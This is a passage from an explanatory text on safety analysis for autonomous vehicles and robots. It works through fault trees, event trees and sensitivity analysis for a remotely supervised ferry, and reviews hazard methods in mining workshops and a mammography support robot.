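The middle column shows where a failure can pass from one party to the other. Even an attentive operator will miss the second boat if the ferry sends no picture of it. The same analysis can help in writing instructions, and *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) discusses using it to develop procedures for underwater inspection vehicles.

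The results depend on the analyst. Ramos and Thieme acknowledge that two people may identify different continuous tasks and divide the work differently. Cheng and colleagues compare several earlier studies of autonomous ships. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, by Ramos and colleagues, found 22 possible human errors, while a later analysis by some of Cheng's team found 190. The studies differed in scope and detail, so the longer list is not necessarily better, and the number of possible errors is a poor measure of how dangerous a ship is.

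### A fault tree for the ferry and the control room

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. At an "or" gate, any one of the causes is enough, while at an "and" gate all of them have to occur. The trees in H-SIA show failures of the ship and the operator in the same diagram, so the analyst can trace a failure from one to the other.

Cheng and colleagues used a different technique for this step, but their list of tasks is enough to sketch a fault tree. The unwanted event is that the operator does not learn of the second boat. It requires two things to go wrong, and the probabilities are invented:

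- No alarm gets through, because the data link is down (1%) **or** because the ferry sends no alarm or the operator misses it (5%).
- The operator does not see the boat on the screen, because the data link is down (1%) **or** because the operator is looking at another ferry (20%).

The alarm fails 5.95% of the time and the screen 20.8% of the time. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, but the same broken link disables both. The correct calculation counts the link once:

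0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2.0%

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. This tree has two: the broken link alone, and a missed alarm combined with a failure to notice the boat on the screen. Half of the risk therefore comes from a single failure, although the design appears to have two safeguards. A second link would help more than a louder alarm. Programming the ferry to stop when it loses the link would not help in this scenario, because the ferry has already stopped in the wrong place.

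Fault trees are less suited to questions of timing. An alarm that sounds two seconds before a collision has worked but may be too late to help, so the analyst has to define failure as "no alarm in time" and decide how much time is enough.

### A year of hazards in an event tree

An event tree is similar to an event sequence diagram but simpler, with a probability on every branch. Suppose a vehicle encounters 100 hazards a year. The machine detects 98% of them, and the operator detects half of those the machine misses and resolves all the hazards detected this way. The machine fails to resolve 1% of the hazards it detects, and the operator resolves 90% of these.

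| What happens | Calculation | Hazards a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine detects and resolves | 100 × 0.98 × 0.99 | 97.02 | Resolved |
| Machine detects but fails to resolve, operator rescues | 100 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.90 | 0.882 | Resolved |
| Machine detects but fails to resolve, operator fails too | 100 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 0.098 | Unresolved |
| Machine misses, operator catches | 100 × 0.02 × 0.50 | 1.00 | Resolved |
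| Both miss | 100 × 0.02 × 0.50 | 1.00 | Unresolved |

The total is 1.098, or about 1.10 unresolved hazards a year. In general:

unresolved = N × [(1 − D) × (1 − C) + D × F × (1 − R)]

N is the number of hazards, and D is the share that the machine detects. C is the share of the machine's misses that the operator catches. F is the share of detected hazards that the machine fails to resolve, and R is the share of those unresolved hazards that the operator then resolves.

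About nine-tenths of the unresolved hazards go undetected, so better braking software would make little difference. The result also depends on defining C as the share of the machine's misses that the operator catches. An operator who detects 90% of all hazards when working alone may catch only half of those misses, because both the operator and the machine have trouble in fog. Using 90% for C would give 0.30 unresolved hazards a year, little more than a quarter of the correct figure.

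Assuming that the operator resolves every missed hazard they detect is optimistic. If one in ten of these detections came too late, the total would rise to 1.20.

The 1.10 unresolved hazards per year is an average. If these hazards occur independently, about one year in three will have none and one in ten will have three or more. Most of the hazards may end without harm. If one in 20 injures somebody, the vehicle will cause an injury about once every 18 years on average.

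### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on each input, usually by changing one input and holding the others fixed. In the table, the four rows after the unchanged case each change one input, and the last row changes two together.

| Change | Unresolved hazards a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| Machine detects 99% instead of 98% | 0.60 |
| Operator catches 60% of the machine's misses instead of half | 0.90 |
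| Machine fails to resolve 0.5% instead of 1% | 1.05 |
| Operator rescues 95% instead of 90% | 1.05 |
| Machine detects 99%, but operator catches only a fifth of its misses | 0.90 |

Raising detection to 99% is by far the best investment if the operator still catches the same share of the machine's misses. That share may fall, because the operator may check less often once the machine misses fewer hazards, and the remaining misses may be the hardest for anybody to see. If the operator catches only a fifth of them, the total is 0.90 unresolved hazards a year instead of 0.60. The improvement would then prevent one unresolved hazard every five years instead of the expected one every two years.

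The improvement could even raise the total. Suppose the engineers reach 99% by making the detector more sensitive, and the extra false alarms keep the operator busy. If the operator then resolves only half of the hazards that the machine fails to resolve, and catches only a fifth of those it misses, the total is 1.30, which is higher than before.

Changing one input at a time misleads because the inputs are not independent. In a team, changing the machine also changes what the operator does. The effect of one condition can also depend on another, as the ferry experiment shows.

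Cheng and colleagues tested 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half regular players of video games. They varied how long participants had before the collision, whether the ferry warned them, how complex the task was and how long they had been watching. With 60 seconds available, everybody took over in time. With 20 seconds, the share who did so varied widely:

| Task | With a warning | Without a warning |
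|---|---|---|
| One ferry in light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries in heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |

With 20 seconds available and three ferries, the warning raised the share of people who took over in time from zero to three-quarters. An analyst who tested it only with 60 seconds available would conclude that it was useless. Similarly, boredom and the warning had no significant effect of their own on how well people steered afterwards, but they did in combination with the available time.

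The remedy is to compare whole designs, estimating all the inputs again for each one, including how the operator will adapt. If one condition affects several inputs, it should appear in the model as a common cause. Cheng and colleagues do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from conditions such as available time to the outcomes they affect. Each outcome has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes.

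The analyst can also vary uncertain inputs over their plausible ranges. If the operator might catch from 20% to 80% of the hazards the machine misses, the original design leaves from 1.70 down to 0.50 hazards unresolved. That range is wider than the expected gain from better detection, so the company should probably measure the catch rate before it buys a new sensor.

### Four methods in three mining workshops

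The event tree can include only the failures that somebody has thought of. Several methods help to find them. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues worked with people from the Australian mining industry to compare four of these methods. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. Eight or nine participants attended each one and spent about 75 minutes on each method.

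HAZID is a guided discussion of known hazards and their causes. Failure Mode and Effects Criticality Analysis (FMECA) examines how each component can fail and how serious the effects would be. STPA identifies unsafe commands. Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) covers the ways people might actually make a decision, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or putting it off.

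Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

| Method | Easy to learn | Effective overall | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 | A broad first look | Relies on knowledge of past incidents |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 | Equipment failures | Hard to apply to people's interactions with machines |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 | Gaps in control | The control diagram takes time to draw |
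| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 | How people decide | No workshop completed the analysis |

The ratings do not show which method is best. The highest-rated and lowest-rated methods differ by only about a quarter of a point in effectiveness, and the follow-up surveys from the haul truck workshop are missing. Every workshop also used the methods in the same order, with HAZID first and STPA last. By the time participants reached STPA, they had already discussed the hazards three times and were probably tired, so the order could have raised or lowered its rating.

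The ratings also measure what participants thought of the methods, which may differ from what the methods found. Hassall and colleagues report that all four methods identified similar information, although SAfER added new insights into what operators need to know and the STPA diagram clarified who interacts with what. Once participants had drawn the diagram, the rest of the STPA analysis was fairly straightforward.

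Hassall and colleagues suggest combining parts of the four methods. An analyst would draw the STPA diagram first, then use HAZID for an existing system or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for a new one, and finish with an extended version of SAfER that also ranks the risks. This seems sensible, since running all four in full would mean discussing many of the same hazards four times. Hassall and colleagues have not yet tested the combination.

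### A robot that holds patients

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used two methods together from the start to study a medical robot. Mammography requires patients to hold difficult positions, and staff cannot support them during the X-ray because of the radiation. The robot has two arms that support patients who lack the strength to hold these positions alone.

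The researchers mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives. They then applied SHARD, which uses the five guide words from the earlier school bus example to find ways information or actions can deviate from the plan. They used STPA to cover unsafe commands that arise from people's interaction with the robot.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, with no broken component involved. For example, a patient might relax after hearing the X-ray machine while the robot is still preparing to hold them for another picture. A list of component failures would probably not include this hazard.

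Stefanakos and colleagues turned the hazards into design requirements that make safety less dependent on people acting at the right moment. This is particularly important for patients, who may encounter the robot only once every three years and so get no practice. Radiographers would use it regularly, but they also have to watch the patient.

The study supports using SHARD and STPA together at an early stage, when changing the design is cheap. It does not show that the two methods together find more hazards than another method would in the same time, and the robot is still a prototype. Neither method produces a failure rate, so a company choosing between two designs that both look safe would need a further step.

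Regulations often leave the choice of method open. *Teaming with industrial cobots* (Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues) notes that standards for robots working alongside people do not prescribe a specific safety assessment method. A reasonable order is to search broadly for hazards with guide words or STPA, arrange the most serious scenarios with H-SIA, and calculate probabilities only for the few that could change a decision.

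### Probabilities for people and software

That last step is disputed. Leveson and Thomas object to treating software and human errors as random failures. A worn bearing may break at any time, but software tends to repeat the same errors. People adapt to the machine and to each other, so an error rate measured last year may not hold after the interface changes.

The *Proceedings* of the workshop where Ramos and Thieme presented H-SIA distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can usually express measurement errors as numbers, for example by stating how far a distance reading may be off. Wrong assumptions in the model are harder to quantify, as is the behaviour of other people, such as a kayaker who turns in front of the ferry.

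Designers and regulators have to judge how likely failures are. Autonomous ships are supposed to be at least as safe as conventional ones, and nobody can check that without estimating how often autonomous ships will have accidents. Decisions depend on such probabilities even when nobody writes them down. For example, a company that puts one operator in charge of ten vehicles has assumed that two vehicles will rarely need the operator at once.

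Software can also have a meaningful failure probability, because the situations it encounters vary even if it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Suppose a detector misses a red light whenever the low sun is behind it, and this is true of 1 in 200 red lights on its routes. The detector then misses 0.5% of red lights. This figure applies only to those routes, that season and that version of the software, but within those limits it is as valid as the failure rate of a bearing.

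The stronger objection is that the numbers are often poor. *Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling* (2021), a master's thesis, used an event sequence diagram, fault trees and a Bayesian network to estimate the collision risk of an uncrewed cargo ship carrying fish feed along the Norwegian coast. It took the frequency of encounters from ship tracking data and equipment failure rates from a handbook, but its data on operators came from a study of underwater vehicles. The calculation made the ship look very reliable and its operators very likely to fail. The thesis attributes the high estimate of operator failure mainly to uncertain inputs. An owner who took these results literally might remove the operators and make the ship more dangerous.

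Experiments produce more relevant numbers, but they need many participants. In the ferry experiment, with 20 seconds available, half of the participants who had watched for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, while none of those who had watched for only five minutes did. Boredom is unlikely to improve steering, so this difference is probably due to chance. The network also leaves out experience, because navigators and gamers did not differ significantly. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of data makes their probabilities uncertain.

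These probabilities are most useful for comparing designs and finding out which inputs matter. They are much weaker as proof that a system is safe enough, because the total leaves out every failure that is missing from the tree. If two designs have estimates of 1.10 and 0.90 and the uncertainty in each is 0.60, the estimates don't show which is safer. Where there are no relevant data, a firm requirement such as "stop if the picture is more than one second old" is better than an invented probability.

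### Testing and updating the model

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare to wait for. In the event tree example, the machine misses two hazards a year. It takes about 100 misses to measure the operator's catch rate to within ten percentage points, so collecting them from one vehicle would take 50 years. A simulator can stage 100 misses in a few days with different operators. The operators will probably be more alert in the simulator than at work, so the measured rate is likely to be too high.

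Simulation can also replace a yes-or-no branch with a more realistic model. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) built a maritime traffic simulator that takes the true positions of ships and adds noise and other errors. They use it to examine how collision avoidance depends on the quality of its input data. This is useful because a yes-or-no branch can count a vessel as detected even when its estimated position is 200 metres off.

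Near misses, meaning hazards that almost caused harm, are the first check on the model in service. The event tree predicts 1.88 rescues by the operator a year, one after a machine miss and 0.88 after a failed resolution. If the operator reports six in the first year, the model is probably wrong, since six or more would occur only about 1% of the time if it were right.

However, reviewers cannot tell from the reports what is wrong. The machine may be missing more hazards than expected, or the operator may be catching a larger share of them. To find out, reviewers have to replay a sample of recordings and look for hazards that neither the machine nor the operator detected. These often leave no other trace, because most missed hazards cause no accident.

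A Bayesian network can help investigate a failure because it also works backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. When Cheng and colleagues set their network to a failed takeover and failed steering, the probability that only 20 seconds had been available rose to 100%, that of a complex task to 85%, and that of no warning to 75%. Investigators could check those conditions first, although the figures have all the weaknesses of the original data.

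Operating data can then gradually replace the initial estimates. Suppose the 98% detection rate came from tests in which the machine missed ten of 500 hazards. In the first year, a fleet of ten vehicles meets 1,000 hazards, and reviewers find that the machine missed 40. Combining the test and operating data gives 50 misses in 1,500 hazards, a detection rate of 96.7%. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate rises from 1.10 to 1.76 unresolved hazards per vehicle a year.

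Simple pooling works only if test and road conditions are comparable. If the tests were easier, the analyst should give them less weight, which will move the estimate closer to the 96% seen in service. A major software update raises the same problem, because the old version's record may be weak evidence of how the new one will perform. The company could replay old recordings through the new software to see which hazards it now detects, but a replay cannot show how operators will respond to the update.

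Sometimes an event tree needs a new branch to account for the data. The tree above assumes that the operator never makes an outcome worse, but in Austin, a Waymo vehicle that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. If an operator turns 0.5% of the machine's correct responses into unresolved hazards, that adds 0.49 a year and raises the original total from 1.10 to 1.58. Data on detection rates would not reveal this hazard, because it arises after the machine has responded correctly.
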